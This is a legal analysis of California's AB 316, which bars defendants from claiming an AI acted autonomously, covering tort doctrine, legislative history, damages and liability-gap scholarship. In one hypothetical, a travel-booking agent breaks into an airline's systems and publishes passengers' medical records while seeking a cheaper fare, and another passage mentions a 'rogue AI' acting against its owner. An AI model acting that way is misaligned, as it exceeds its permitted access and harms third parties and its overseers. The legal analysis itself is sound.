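# California's AB 316 and the "AI acted autonomously" defense

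## The tort rules behind AB 316 and how the bill became law

AB 316 is a California law that bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added one section, 1714.46, to the state's Civil Code. The section has been in force since January 1, 2026. Legislative staff called the barred argument the autonomy defense. The act does not change the rest of California tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which the injured person can sue. How much the ban matters therefore depends on what a plaintiff already had to prove and what else a defendant could already argue.

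### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most injury suits in California start from section 1714(a) of the Civil Code. *AB 316* (2025), the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the bill, explains that under this section people are responsible for their willful acts and for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property or themselves, except to the extent that the injured person brought the injury on themselves.

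The part about ordinary care is the law of negligence. The plaintiff must prove four things: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the injury, and the injury did real damage. Shiran Zohar, a consultant to the Assembly Judiciary Committee, applied these elements to an invented company in the committee's March 2025 analysis, which CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) reproduces. "XYZ Corp." sells AI navigation software for self-driving cars. To save money, it skips several recommended safety protocols and never properly tests how the software handles construction zones. A car running the software meets an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. XYZ owed the public a reasonably safe product and breached that duty by skipping tests that a reasonable software company would have run. The pedestrian's damages include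 medical bills and lost wages.

Causation is the element that autonomy complicates, and it has two parts. The breach must be an actual cause of the injury, which in California means a substantial factor in bringing it about. It must also be a proximate cause, which depends largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have expected harm of this general kind. XYZ did not have to foresee this particular closure or pedestrian. Zohar reasoned that a crash at a closed road was foreseeable because navigation software has to handle closed roads.

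Under strict liability, which California courts have applied to defective products since *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a manufacturer, distributor or retailer is liable for the harm a defect causes, however careful it was. The defect may be a manufacturing flaw, a design flaw or a missing warning. Courts treat a design as defective if the product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. The plaintiff still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Zohar pointed out that it was unclear whether an AI system even counts as a "product", and AB 316 does not settle that question.

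A defendant can win by rebutting any one of these elements, and the burden of proof stays with the plaintiff. XYZ might show that its tests were adequate, or that the crash would have happened anyway. An affirmative defense, by contrast, defeats or reduces liability even if the plaintiff's claims are all true, and the defendant has to plead and prove it.

A common example is the plaintiff's own carelessness. Under the comparative fault rule of *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), a careless plaintiff loses part of the award instead of all of it, so a pedestrian with $100,000 of losses and 20 percent of the blame collects $80,000. Comparative fault also extends to other wrongdoers. XYZ could try to shift part of the damages to the carmaker for leaving out a manual override.

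A superseding cause helps the defendant more. It is a later, independent and unforeseeable event that breaks the causal chain between the defendant's conduct and the harm. A contractor who leaves a trench unfenced is liable to a person who stumbles into it after dark, but if a stranger throws someone in, a court may well treat the stranger's act as a superseding cause and not hold the contractor liable.

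The form of the autonomy defense that concerned Zohar treats the AI like the stranger. XYZ would concede the missing tests but argue that the software's own "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause. If that argument succeeded, the pedestrian would collect nothing from XYZ. The pedestrian couldn't collect from the software either because, as one of the bill's sponsors later reminded the governor, it has no liability insurance or bank account.

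### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Legislative staff knew of one case, from Canada, in which a defendant had tried a similar defense. In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could book a full-fare ticket and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's policy required the request before the flight. Air Canada refused the discount, and Moffatt brought a claim before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decided it in February 2024.

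Air Canada argued that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer, which led to the correct policy. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including chatbots. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers said the second argument implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it, reasoning that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its chatbot accurate, held it liable for negligent misrepresentation, and ordered it to pay $812.02 in damages and tribunal fees.

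The case was influential in Sacramento, perhaps more than it should have been. The Senate committee quoted a BBC report that attributes the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline. In the decision itself, as quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), Rivers complains that the airline had not explained its position, then introduces the phrase with the words "In effect, Air Canada suggests". The one known example of the defense is therefore partly an adjudicator's reconstruction of a badly explained argument.

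The argument also concerned whose statement the chatbot's answer was. Air Canada does not seem to have claimed that the error was an unforeseeable event that broke the chain of causation, as a well-advised AI company presumably would. A Canadian tribunal's decision also does not bind California courts. *Moffatt* is decent evidence that companies will make such arguments, but it doesn't help much in predicting how an American judge would treat a better one.

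The Senate Judiciary Committee found no examples of a defendant successfully arguing that an AI had acted autonomously. Zohar knew of no U.S. case in which a defendant had even raised that defense, and described the bill as "largely preemptive". When the parents of a minor who died by suicide sued the chatbot company Character.AI in Florida, the company sought dismissal partly on the ground that it offered a service, not a product, but it made no autonomy argument. Other AI defendants had relied on the First Amendment, on Section 230 (the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post), or on gaps in the plaintiff's proof.

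### Krell, the sponsors and the case for acting early

Maggy Krell, a Democratic Assembly member from Sacramento, authored the bill. As a state prosecutor, she had led California's case over sex trafficking against the operators of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, so she was familiar with the question of when a technology company is responsible for what happens through its product. In the same session, she carried AB 1137, a bill on reporting child sexual abuse material.

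Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's argument for AB 316 was mostly about incentives. She told the committees that AI systems were becoming more autonomous and taking part in more important decisions, so the harm they could do was growing, and that AI in social media had already hurt young people in particular. She argued that companies that benefit from AI should answer for that harm. Removing a possible defense, she said, would encourage "careful vetting of AI products before they are used" and leave a legal entity to hold accountable. In her office's press release on the signing, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, she cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm or even suicide".

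In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes or champions it. AB 316's sponsors were the Children's Advocacy Institute, at the University of San Diego School of Law, and the Organization for Social Media Safety. Both argued for the bill on the grounds that, without a statute, courts would need decades to decide who is responsible when an autonomous system hurts someone. The institute said that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store, and 20 years to work out how negligence and public nuisance apply to the harms caused by "these companies". The median California appeal takes about a year and a half, not counting the trial.

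In its *Request for Signature* (2025), a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, the Children's Advocacy Institute also cited social media as a warning, arguing that platforms had behaved recklessly toward children because Section 230 had left their liability in doubt for so long. It drew a comparison with the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog.

The sponsors' argument about delay is good but limited. Settling a question by statute takes little effort, and they only needed to show that companies with large legal budgets might litigate the defense for years, not that it would succeed. But the Amazon example is a rather poor fit for AB 316. The courts took a long time to decide whether product liability applied to Amazon at all. The equivalent question for AI is whether a model or a chatbot is a product, and the bill leaves that to the courts.

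The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a project of California Common Cause, supported AB 316 but wrote to the Senate committee that the bill "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof". The group wanted California to build a full liability regime for AI and regarded AB 316 as a small step toward one. Labor unions, privacy groups and Consumer Attorneys of California also backed the bill.

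### The objections, the votes and the September amendment

The bill moved through the Legislature in under eight months, on the dates and votes recorded in LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

| Date (2025) | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| January 24 | Krell introduces the bill | |
| March 25 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 12-0 |
| April 28 | Amendment adds "modified" | |
| May 6 | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11-2 |
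| May 19 | Assembly floor | 70-1 |
| June 24 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12-0 |
| August 29 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 7-0 |
| September 2 | Senate amendment on other defenses and evidence | |
| September 8 | Senate floor | 38-0 |
| September 9 | Assembly agrees to the Senate amendments | 78-0 |
| October 13 | Newsom signs; the bill becomes chapter 672 of the statutes of 2025 | |

The bill Krell introduced covered a defendant that "developed or used" AI (California Legislature, *California Assembly Bill AB316 Latest Draft*, 2025). The April amendment added companies that modify a system someone else built. Only two members, Democrats Josh Lowenthal and Tina McKinnor, voted against the bill at any stage, and Lowenthal had switched to yes by the time it reached the Assembly floor.

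Three business groups opposed AB 316. TechNet, a network of technology executives, told the Assembly that the bill risked effectively imposing strict liability. It argued that removing the autonomy defense would also remove defenses based on foreseeability, careful design and user error, and would lead to frivolous lawsuits. TechNet also complained that the bill put developers and users under the same liability without specifying how courts should divide responsibility among them.

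Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the bill premature because California was still debating how to allocate responsibility among the companies that build foundation models, the companies that build applications on them, and the people who use those applications. It wrote that AB 316 "puts the cart before the horse" by barring a defense before anyone had settled what plaintiffs may claim. It argued that the resulting uncertainty would discourage investment and slow an industry that, by the group's count, pays California more than $20 billion a year in taxes.

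Josh Tosney, who wrote the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, was not persuaded. He wrote that the bill removed a theoretical defense that no one appeared to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway. He said it did not change the basis for liability, let alone impose strict liability. He saw no explanation of why the bill would stifle innovation or why a defendant should be able to escape liability by blaming its own tool, and he asked what recourse injured plaintiffs would then have.

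Tosney had the stronger argument on strict liability, because a plaintiff suing in negligence still had to prove that the defendant was careless, and strict liability requires no such proof. But TechNet's worry about foreseeability had some support in the Legislature's own papers. Zohar had written in March that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably", and that the bill sought to rule out that argument. Negligence plaintiffs must prove foreseeability, so a law that actually stopped defendants from disputing it would relieve plaintiffs of part of their case.

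By June the opposition had narrowed to a concern about evidence. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's main business lobby, wrote jointly that they understood the bill's aim but were concerned that a court might read it to bar any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that the bill only prevented defendants from asserting that AI had caused the harm on its own. Plaintiffs would still have to establish every element of their claims, and defendants could still present evidence in rebuttal.

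That assurance appeared only in a committee analysis until the September 2 amendment put most of it into the bill. Under the new subdivision, a defendant may still present any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, and other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity. The two groups had listed the same subjects in their letter.

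A judge who consults the legislative history will find some inconsistency. When the bill returned to the Assembly, Zohar's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) described the new protection for evidence of foreseeability, but a page later it repeated the March sentence about foreclosing the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably.

It is unclear whether the opponents then withdrew. The Children's Advocacy Institute told Newsom on September 10 that the Senate amendments had "removed opposition to the bill". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) still lists CalChamber and TechNet as opponents, but staff verified that list on September 2, the day of the amendment, so it may not reflect a later withdrawal.

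CalChamber's own final status report, dated October 17, is better evidence. It marked the bill "Oppose Unless Amended" and repeated the objection about evidence almost word for word (CalChamber, 2025). This suggests that CalChamber never formally withdrew its opposition, even if it stopped fighting the bill. The entry could be out of date, but that seems less likely because the same report recorded that CalChamber had dropped its opposition to other bills after amendments, including a wildfire bill that legislators amended on September 10. TechNet does not appear to have announced a change of position. Chamber of Progress had already disappeared from the Senate's list of opponents in June, before the amendment, and gave no public reason.

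### SB 813 and SB 53

AB 316 takes one argument away from defendants, but another bill of the same session would have given some AI developers a strong new one. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, proposed that private bodies designated by the attorney general certify AI models and applications as safe. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) described certification as bringing civil immunity for harm the system caused. By June the committee was describing the protection as a rebuttable presumption against liability, which a plaintiff could overcome with enough evidence. The bill died in the Senate Appropriations Committee. CalChamber did not support it, objecting that the certification process lacked clear and objective criteria.

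Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 became law as a transparency statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes it as a pared-down version of SB 1047, another Wiener bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report risks. SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general sue a developer whose violations led to serious harm. Wiener left that provision out of SB 53, which allows fines for breaking its disclosure rules but creates no liability for the harm itself. Newsom also signed SB 243, which gives injured people a new right to sue but covers only companion chatbots.

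## What section 1714.46 forbids and what it still allows

California Civil Code section 1714.46 has fewer than 130 words. Subdivision (a) defines AI, and subdivision (b) bars the autonomy defense. Subdivision (c), which the Senate added in September 2025, lists what a defendant may still present.

### The text, clause by clause

The definition covers any engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input "how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments". Such systems vary in autonomy, and the section sets no minimum. The wording comes from AB 2885, a 2024 law that gave California a uniform definition of AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) interprets it as covering everything from search engines and social media algorithms to the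 most advanced frontier models. A system that recommends films therefore falls under the same rule as an agent that writes and runs its own code. Software that only follows fixed rules is probably outside the definition, but it has no autonomy that the company selling it could blame for harm.

Subdivision (b) applies to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI. Users include hospitals, landlords, employers and public bodies. According to the fiscal notes in the *Concurrence in Senate Amendments*, state and local agencies that use AI could face more civil liability.

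The bar applies in any civil action, not only in cases about negligence or physical injury. This includes suits for fraud or discrimination, in which the plaintiff may have to prove intent. An employer cannot argue that its hiring software discriminated autonomously, but it can still argue that it never intended to discriminate, because that disputes part of the plaintiff's case. The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asked how claims that require intent would work when an AI causes the harm, and section 1714.46 does not settle this.

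The bar applies once the AI is alleged to have caused the harm, even if the plaintiff hasn't yet proved it. The text doesn't specify who must make the allegation. A patient might sue a hospital over a wrong diagnosis and learn only from the hospital's defense that AI had produced it. A court would presumably apply the bar there too, since otherwise plaintiffs who didn't know AI was involved would lose its protection.

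Where the bar applies, autonomy "shall not be a defense", and the defendant "may not assert" it. The first phrase means that a jury could not excuse the defendant on that ground even if it believed the AI acted autonomously. The second stops the defendant from raising the argument in court, where a lawyer might otherwise use it to win sympathy or confuse the issue.

Subdivision (c) preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence of other parties' comparative fault. A defendant can still argue, for example, that the plaintiff sued too late or signed a valid waiver.

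### One suit from complaint to verdict

Suppose that the Assembly's invented company, XYZ Corp., developed the self-driving car that accelerated at a road closure and hit a pedestrian, and that a taxi company operated the car. The pedestrian sues both companies for negligence, XYZ as the developer for skipping tests and the taxi company as the deployer for running the car without monitoring it.

The complaint alleges that the software caused the crash, so the bar applies from the start. Each company then files an answer that denies the allegations it disputes and lists its affirmative defenses. XYZ can deny that its testing was inadequate and plead that the pedestrian was careless. If it also pleads that the software acted autonomously, the pedestrian can ask the judge to strike that defense.

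Before trial, either company can move for summary judgment, which a judge grants when the undisputed facts leave nothing for a jury to decide. Causation arguments sometimes succeed at this stage. The law firm Severson describes a 2018 case, *Novak v. Continental Tire*, about a man who depended on a motorized scooter after a car accident. Years later, a driver who failed to yield hit and killed him in a crosswalk. His daughter blamed the tire company for failing to warn about the tire involved in the first accident. The Court of Appeal held that the failure to warn had not proximately caused his death, because the second accident was not a foreseeable result of it.

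If XYZ argued that its own software played the same role as that driver, the pedestrian would object under section 1714.46. XYZ could still seek summary judgment on other grounds, for instance by showing that the crash would have happened no matter how thoroughly XYZ had tested.

The judge also decides what evidence the jury may hear. The California Supreme Court's *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc.* (1997) gives some idea of how a judge might handle a barred argument. It concerned the neighboring section 1714.45, which then shielded tobacco companies from liability to smokers. Harvey Richards, a shipyard worker and longtime smoker, sued several asbestos manufacturers over his lung disease. One of them, Owens-Illinois, wanted the jury to assign part of the fault to tobacco companies that were not in the suit. The trial judge excluded all evidence of those companies' fault, and the Supreme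 Court agreed that Owens-Illinois could not shift fault to them. But the jury did hear that smoking damages the lungs and that Richards had been negligent to smoke.

A judge could draw a similar line under section 1714.46. XYZ could introduce logs, test results and expert testimony about how the software behaved, but its lawyer could not tell the jury that the software, rather than XYZ, was to blame. This would largely address the business groups' concern that courts might exclude any evidence about an AI system.

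At the end of the trial, the judge instructs the jury on the law. California's model instruction on superseding cause, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 432. Affirmative Defense* (2025), has a blank for the name of a third party whose later misconduct the defendant blames. The defendant must prove four things:

- The third party acted after the defendant did.
- A reasonable person would consider the third party's conduct highly unusual.
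- The defendant had no reason to expect it.
- The resulting harm was of a different kind from what a reasonable person would have expected from the defendant's own conduct.

XYZ could ask for this instruction if a road crew had carelessly removed the barriers just before the crash. If the case involved a saboteur instead, XYZ could use a companion instruction on intentional and criminal acts, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025). XYZ would have much more trouble naming the software in the blank.

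Even before AB 316, XYZ could not have escaped liability merely by showing that the software's behavior contributed to the crash. Under a standard jury instruction from 2003, a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in the harm is responsible even if "some other person, condition, or event" was also a substantial factor. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2026), a July supplement that reprints this instruction, lists no new or revised instruction on section 1714.46. A lawyer who wants the judge to explain the section's ban to jurors may therefore have to draft the explanation.

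The section does not create strict liability, because the pedestrian still has to prove every element of negligence. Suppose XYZ had tested the software in construction zones as thoroughly as any reasonable company would, and the car had crashed anyway. The pedestrian could not prove a breach, so XYZ would not need the forbidden defense that the software acted autonomously. Under strict liability for a defective product, XYZ's care would not protect it from liability. The law firm Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* likewise advises that companies with reasonable safeguards, appropriate testing and adequate records can still show that they acted properly.

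### Dividing the damages

If the pedestrian wins, the jury divides the fault into percentages. How much each company owes then depends on *Civil Code section 1431.2*, which California voters adopted in 1986 as part of Proposition 51. The section separates economic damages, such as medical bills and lost earnings, from non-economic damages, such as pain and emotional distress. Defendants are jointly liable for the economic damages, so the plaintiff can collect the full amount, minus the plaintiff's own share of fault, from any one of them. Each defendant owes only its own percentage of the non-economic damages.

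A defendant can owe a much smaller share of the non-economic damages than of the economic damages. The jury in *Richards* put only 1 percent of the fault on Owens-Illinois, so the company owed 1 percent of the $275,000 in non-economic damages. But it was jointly liable for all $5,000 in economic damages, less Richards's own 2.5 percent share and a credit for earlier settlements.

Suppose the pedestrian has $100,000 in economic losses and $400,000 in non-economic losses. The jury finds the pedestrian 10 percent at fault, the taxi company 30 percent and XYZ 60 percent. The table compares that verdict with one in which the jury is allowed to assign fault to the AI, gives it 45 percent and halves each company's share.

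| | No share for the AI | 45 percent for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fault of the pedestrian | 10% | 10% |
| Fault of the taxi company (deployer) | 30% | 15% |
| Fault of XYZ (developer) | 60% | 30% |
| Economic damages, from either company | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Non-economic damages from the taxi company | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Non-economic damages from XYZ | $240,000 | $120,000 |
| Total the pedestrian can collect | $450,000 | $270,000 |

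The missing $180,000 is 45 percent of the non-economic loss. Nobody would pay it, because the AI has no money.

Existing law very probably already barred listing the AI on the verdict form. In *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that a jury must count everyone whose fault contributed to the injury, including people the plaintiff cannot sue. *Richards* then limited the count to "tortfeasors", meaning those who have committed a legal wrong. Software owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit such a wrong. *Richards* also repeated an older rule that an innocent event, such as an act of God, does not excuse a wrongdoer whose conduct was also a cause of the injury, and an AI system is closer to such an event than to a careless employer.

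Neither decision involved AI, so AB 316 removes any remaining doubt. Subdivision (c) supports the same conclusion, since it preserves evidence about the fault of a "person or entity". A defendant might argue that an AI system is an entity, but that would revive the theory legislators had in mind when they cited *Moffatt*.

The section does not protect plaintiffs when a defendant blames another company. In *DaFonte*, a 15-year-old farm worker whose arm was caught in a grape harvester sued the machine's manufacturer. The jury assigned 45 percent of the fault to his employer, which reduced his award by $135,000. He could not sue the employer for that amount because workers' compensation was his only remedy against it. Similarly, if XYZ were bankrupt, the pedestrian could collect $210,000 from the taxi company and would lose the other $240,000. The taxi company may not blame the software, but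 it can reduce what it owes by blaming the company that built it.

Strict product liability is an exception. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted, any one of several companies responsible for a defective product may have to compensate the victim in full, and courts could extend this rule to AI applications they classify as products. The exception applies to companies that supplied the same product, such as a manufacturer and a retailer. It does not cover outsiders such as the employer in *DaFonte*, whose share still reduced the worker's award even though the worker had also sued over a product defect. If a dealer had sold the pedestrian a defective car that ran XYZ's software, the dealer and XYZ might each owe the full $450,000. A taxi company that merely used the car would probably fall outside the exception.

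### "Nobody could have foreseen what the model did"

A defendant's lawyer might tell the jury that nobody could have foreseen what the model did. Whether section 1714.46 allows this argument depends on how broadly a court reads subdivision (b).

On a narrow reading, the section bars only attempts to blame the AI as a separate actor. XYZ could not describe its software as an agent that is responsible for its own decisions, but it could still argue that the software's behavior was so extraordinary that the skipped tests should not count as the legal cause of the crash. The strongest support for this reading is subdivision (c), which expressly preserves evidence on causation and foreseeability. Even before the amendment, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the bill in similar terms, assuring opponents that defendants could rebut every element of the plaintiff's case. Law firms have mostly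 read the section this way. Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". According to O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025), defendants are responsible for harm from their AI unless another defense relieves them, such as that their actions did not in fact cause it.

On a broad reading, the conduct of a defendant's AI can never be a superseding cause. Subdivision (c) preserves any *other* affirmative defense, but if a company says its software's unforeseeable decision broke the causal chain, it is arguably raising the autonomy defense under a more technical name. The Assembly's papers support this reading. The *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* describes the bill as preventing defendants from pointing to an AI's autonomous conduct as an "independent cause". It adds that the pedestrian would win by proving flaws in XYZ's design or testing, whatever the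 software "decided". The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the bill could matter when an AI does something that its owner did not want and no human design choice explains.

The same committee wondered whether the owner of a rogue AI might use an argument from employment law. Employers are generally liable for what employees do within the scope of their duties, so the owner could argue that the AI had acted outside its duties. This argument treats the AI as a separate actor, so either reading should rule it out.

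Subdivision (c) makes the choice harder because it lists evidence on causation and foreseeability under affirmative defenses, although both are normally part of the plaintiff's case. A very literal judge might conclude that the clause preserves such evidence only when it supports an affirmative defense. That would be odd, because subdivision (b) does not relieve the plaintiff of proving either. Superseding cause is the affirmative defense that most obviously involves both, which gives the narrow reading some further support. But defendants usually invoke that defense to blame another person, such as a negligent driver or a saboteur, so the clause has a purpose on the broad reading too.

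In most injury cases the two readings should produce the same result, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable. The California Supreme Court held that the grocery chain Ralphs, whose truck had stopped beside a freeway, owed a duty of care to drivers who might hit the truck. The court reasoned that drivers sometimes lose control and leave the road, so a collision with an obstacle there was not categorically unforeseeable. By that standard, XYZ's argument fails even if no engineer could have predicted that the software would accelerate at a road closure.

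The choice of reading matters more when an AI causes a different kind of harm from the one its developer was careless about. Suppose a company releases a travel-booking agent that it knows sometimes books the wrong dates. While looking for a cheaper fare, the agent breaks into an airline's computers and publishes passengers' medical records. On the narrow reading, the company could argue, and would have to prove, that the break-in was a superseding cause. On the broad reading, the judge would refuse to instruct the jury on superseding cause.

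Even then, a passenger who sued would not win automatically. Breach requires conduct that creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm. If no reasonable company would have anticipated a break-in, the passenger might fail to prove breach, and much of the evidence the company wanted for its defense would be admissible on that issue. A California appeals court remarked in 1965 that a finding of superseding cause amounts to a finding that the harm was not part of the risk the defendant had created. The broad reading removes one way of arguing this, but the defendant could still dispute what risk it created.

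A court will probably take a position between the two readings. It would most likely let XYZ argue that it had no reason to expect this kind of harm, and call engineers to testify to that, but not let it argue that the software's decision replaced its own negligence as the cause. Under *DaFonte*, judges start with the words of a statute, and the words of subdivision (c) preserve evidence of foreseeability. The Assembly's sentence about foreclosing the argument that an AI acted unforeseeably should carry little weight against subdivision (c), because it dates from March 2025, before that subdivision existed. But if a company could present its AI's decision as a superseding cause, subdivision (b) would bar little more than the claim that software is a legal person, which courts were unlikely to accept anyway.

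### Harm before 2026 and systems with several makers

Section 1714.46 has no clause on harm that occurred before January 1, 2026, or on suits that were already pending. The Legislature included such a clause in section 1714.45, which expressly applied to product liability suits "pending on, or commenced after, January 1, 1988". California courts generally presume that a new statute does not govern earlier events unless the Legislature provides otherwise. They therefore applied Proposition 51 only to claims that arose after it took effect. Under that presumption, someone injured by a chatbot in 2025 could not rely on section 1714.46, even in a suit filed in 2026.

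Plaintiffs could reply that the words "may not assert" regulate how lawyers conduct a trial, and that courts often apply new procedural rules to any trial held after they take effect. They could also argue that the section clarified existing law, since legislative staff doubted that the autonomy defense would have succeeded without it. Unlike section 1714.45, however, section 1714.46 contains no statement that it declares existing law. The dispute may not matter much in practice, because a defendant who persuaded a judge that the section did not apply to a 2025 injury would still have to persuade the judge that the autonomy defense existed.

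The Legislature also left "developed", "modified" and "used" undefined. Baker Botts reads the three words as covering the entire supply chain: the company that builds a foundation model, the company that fine-tunes it, the integrator that puts it into a product, and the business that deploys it, even one with little insight into how the model works. Because section 1714.46 bars the same defense for all of them, a court will rarely need to decide whether a company that fine-tunes a model is its developer or its modifier. The section still leaves the jury to decide how much of the fault each company bears.

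The law is harder to apply to companies that may not fit any of the three words, such as a cloud provider that rents out computers or a firm that sold training data. If another company had extensively retrained an openly available model, the original developer could also argue that it had developed a different AI system from the one that caused the harm. Usually it would do better to blame the company that retrained the model, as subdivision (c) allows.

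Another gap appears when two AI systems interact. Subdivision (b) stops a defendant from arguing that "the artificial intelligence" caused the harm autonomously, which in context seems to mean the AI that the defendant developed, modified or used. If another company's delivery robot ran into the road and made the taxi swerve into the pedestrian, the taxi company could apparently still blame the robot, normally by arguing that its operator was careless. If the operator had done nothing wrong, the taxi company might instead argue that the robot itself was a superseding cause, and the wording of section 1714.46 does not clearly prevent that argument.

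## The debate over AI liability gaps

A liability gap exists when an AI system causes harm but existing law makes no person or company pay for it. Scholars worried about such gaps years before AB 316, mainly because tort law depends on finding a human who did something wrong. Simon Chesterman, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (2020), called the rule of law "the epitome of anthropocentrism". Humans make, interpret and enforce legal rules, and even a corporation's obligations trace back to human decisions, so a truly autonomous AI system does not fit this framework.

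Miriam Buiten and colleagues wrote in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2023) that a machine-learning system may act in ways humans would not have considered, which gives the people behind it less control over the outcome. This matters because liability prevents accidents only by influencing people who can do something about them. Rachum-Twaig (2020) was more pessimistic, arguing that negligence, strict liability and compulsory no-fault insurance all fail to deal adequately with AI-based robots.

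The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted Chesterman and Buiten in its analysis of AB 316 but also presented the opposite view. Judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that a special "law of cyberspace" made no more sense than a "law of the horse", because general legal principles could handle most of the new problems. Cass Sunstein recently extended the argument to AI and freedom of speech. The committee pointed out that plaintiffs in AI cases were already finding human conduct to sue over, such as designing a tool to discriminate, using one to fix prices, or carelessly letting children talk to a harmful chatbot.

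Whether general principles are enough depends on the gap. There are at least seven, and AB 316 does not affect them equally.

| Gap | Why the plaintiff may lose | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Blame placed on the machine | The company says the AI was responsible | Closes it |
| Unforeseeable behavior | Nobody could have expected this kind of harm | Narrows it, if courts read the ban broadly |
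| Black-box systems | The plaintiff cannot show what went wrong or who was careless | Leaves it alone |
| Torts that require intent | The company did not intend what its AI did | Leaves it alone |
| Many companies sharing one system | Each company blames the others | Narrows it slightly |
| Harm despite reasonable care | Nobody was careless | Leaves it alone |
| Defendants too poor to pay | The damages exceed the company's assets | Leaves it alone |

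Legal scholars have written much more about these gaps than about AB 316, probably because hardly anyone in the debate wants courts to accept the autonomy defense. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites the law in a footnote listing recent bills and statutes on AI liability. The main disagreement is over whether negligence law makes AI companies pay often enough even when they can't use the autonomy defense.

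### Blaming the machine and legal personhood

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that hires human writers is liable for their mistakes. Letting it escape that liability by using AI instead would, he writes, be "a massive handout to companies", and would give firms an extra reason to replace doctors and lawyers with software. Schneier cites a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. The court rejected the argument that users could check the answers themselves and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

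The autonomy defense would be more dangerous if AI systems became legal persons. A company could then blame another defendant that had its own legal duties but probably no money to pay damages. AB 316 guards against this by barring the defense regardless of an AI system's legal status.

Some scholars want AI agents to have legal duties, but not to protect companies. The Institute for Law and AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* criticizes what it calls the "Fictive Approach", in which a court asks whether an AI's action would have been illegal if a human had done it. That question becomes awkward when the agent can copy itself, erase its memory or deal with hundreds of people at once.

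If software owed such duties in California, the rule in *Richards* would no longer keep it off the verdict form, and a defendant could ask the jury to assign the AI a share of the fault. Section 1714.46 would then be the main obstacle to that request.

### Unforeseeable behavior

Cecil Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, imagines a hospital whose AI agent schedules operations and wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list, who dies as a result. The family will describe the risk in general terms, saying that a scheduling system might delay urgent care, while the developer will describe the exact chain of events and say that nobody could have predicted it. The outcome may depend on which description the court accepts.

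Abungu agrees with the scholars Gabriel Weil and Maarten Herbosch that only the general type of harm should need to be foreseeable. He adds his own reason for resolving doubts in the plaintiff's favor, which is that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they engineered. AI systems are opaque and unpredictable partly because developers make what he calls "abstraction choices", choosing accuracy and efficiency over designs that people can interpret.

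The argument is persuasive if a more interpretable design would have worked. If none existed, the developer's only real choice was whether to release the system, and releasing it was less obviously wrong.

Abungu's main reform would also change little in California. He wants courts to decide in broad categories whether a developer owes a duty of care, for instance by accepting that autonomous agents may injure people through malfunction, misalignment or misuse. California courts already decide duty by category, as they did in the case of the Ralphs truck parked beside the freeway. Disputes over the particular facts come later, when the jury considers breach and proximate cause, and Abungu would leave those stages largely unchanged. Subdivision (c) of section 1714.46 preserves the same disputes. AB 316 therefore narrows this gap only if courts adopt the broad reading and refuse to treat an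 AI's behavior as a superseding cause.

### Black boxes and proof of fault

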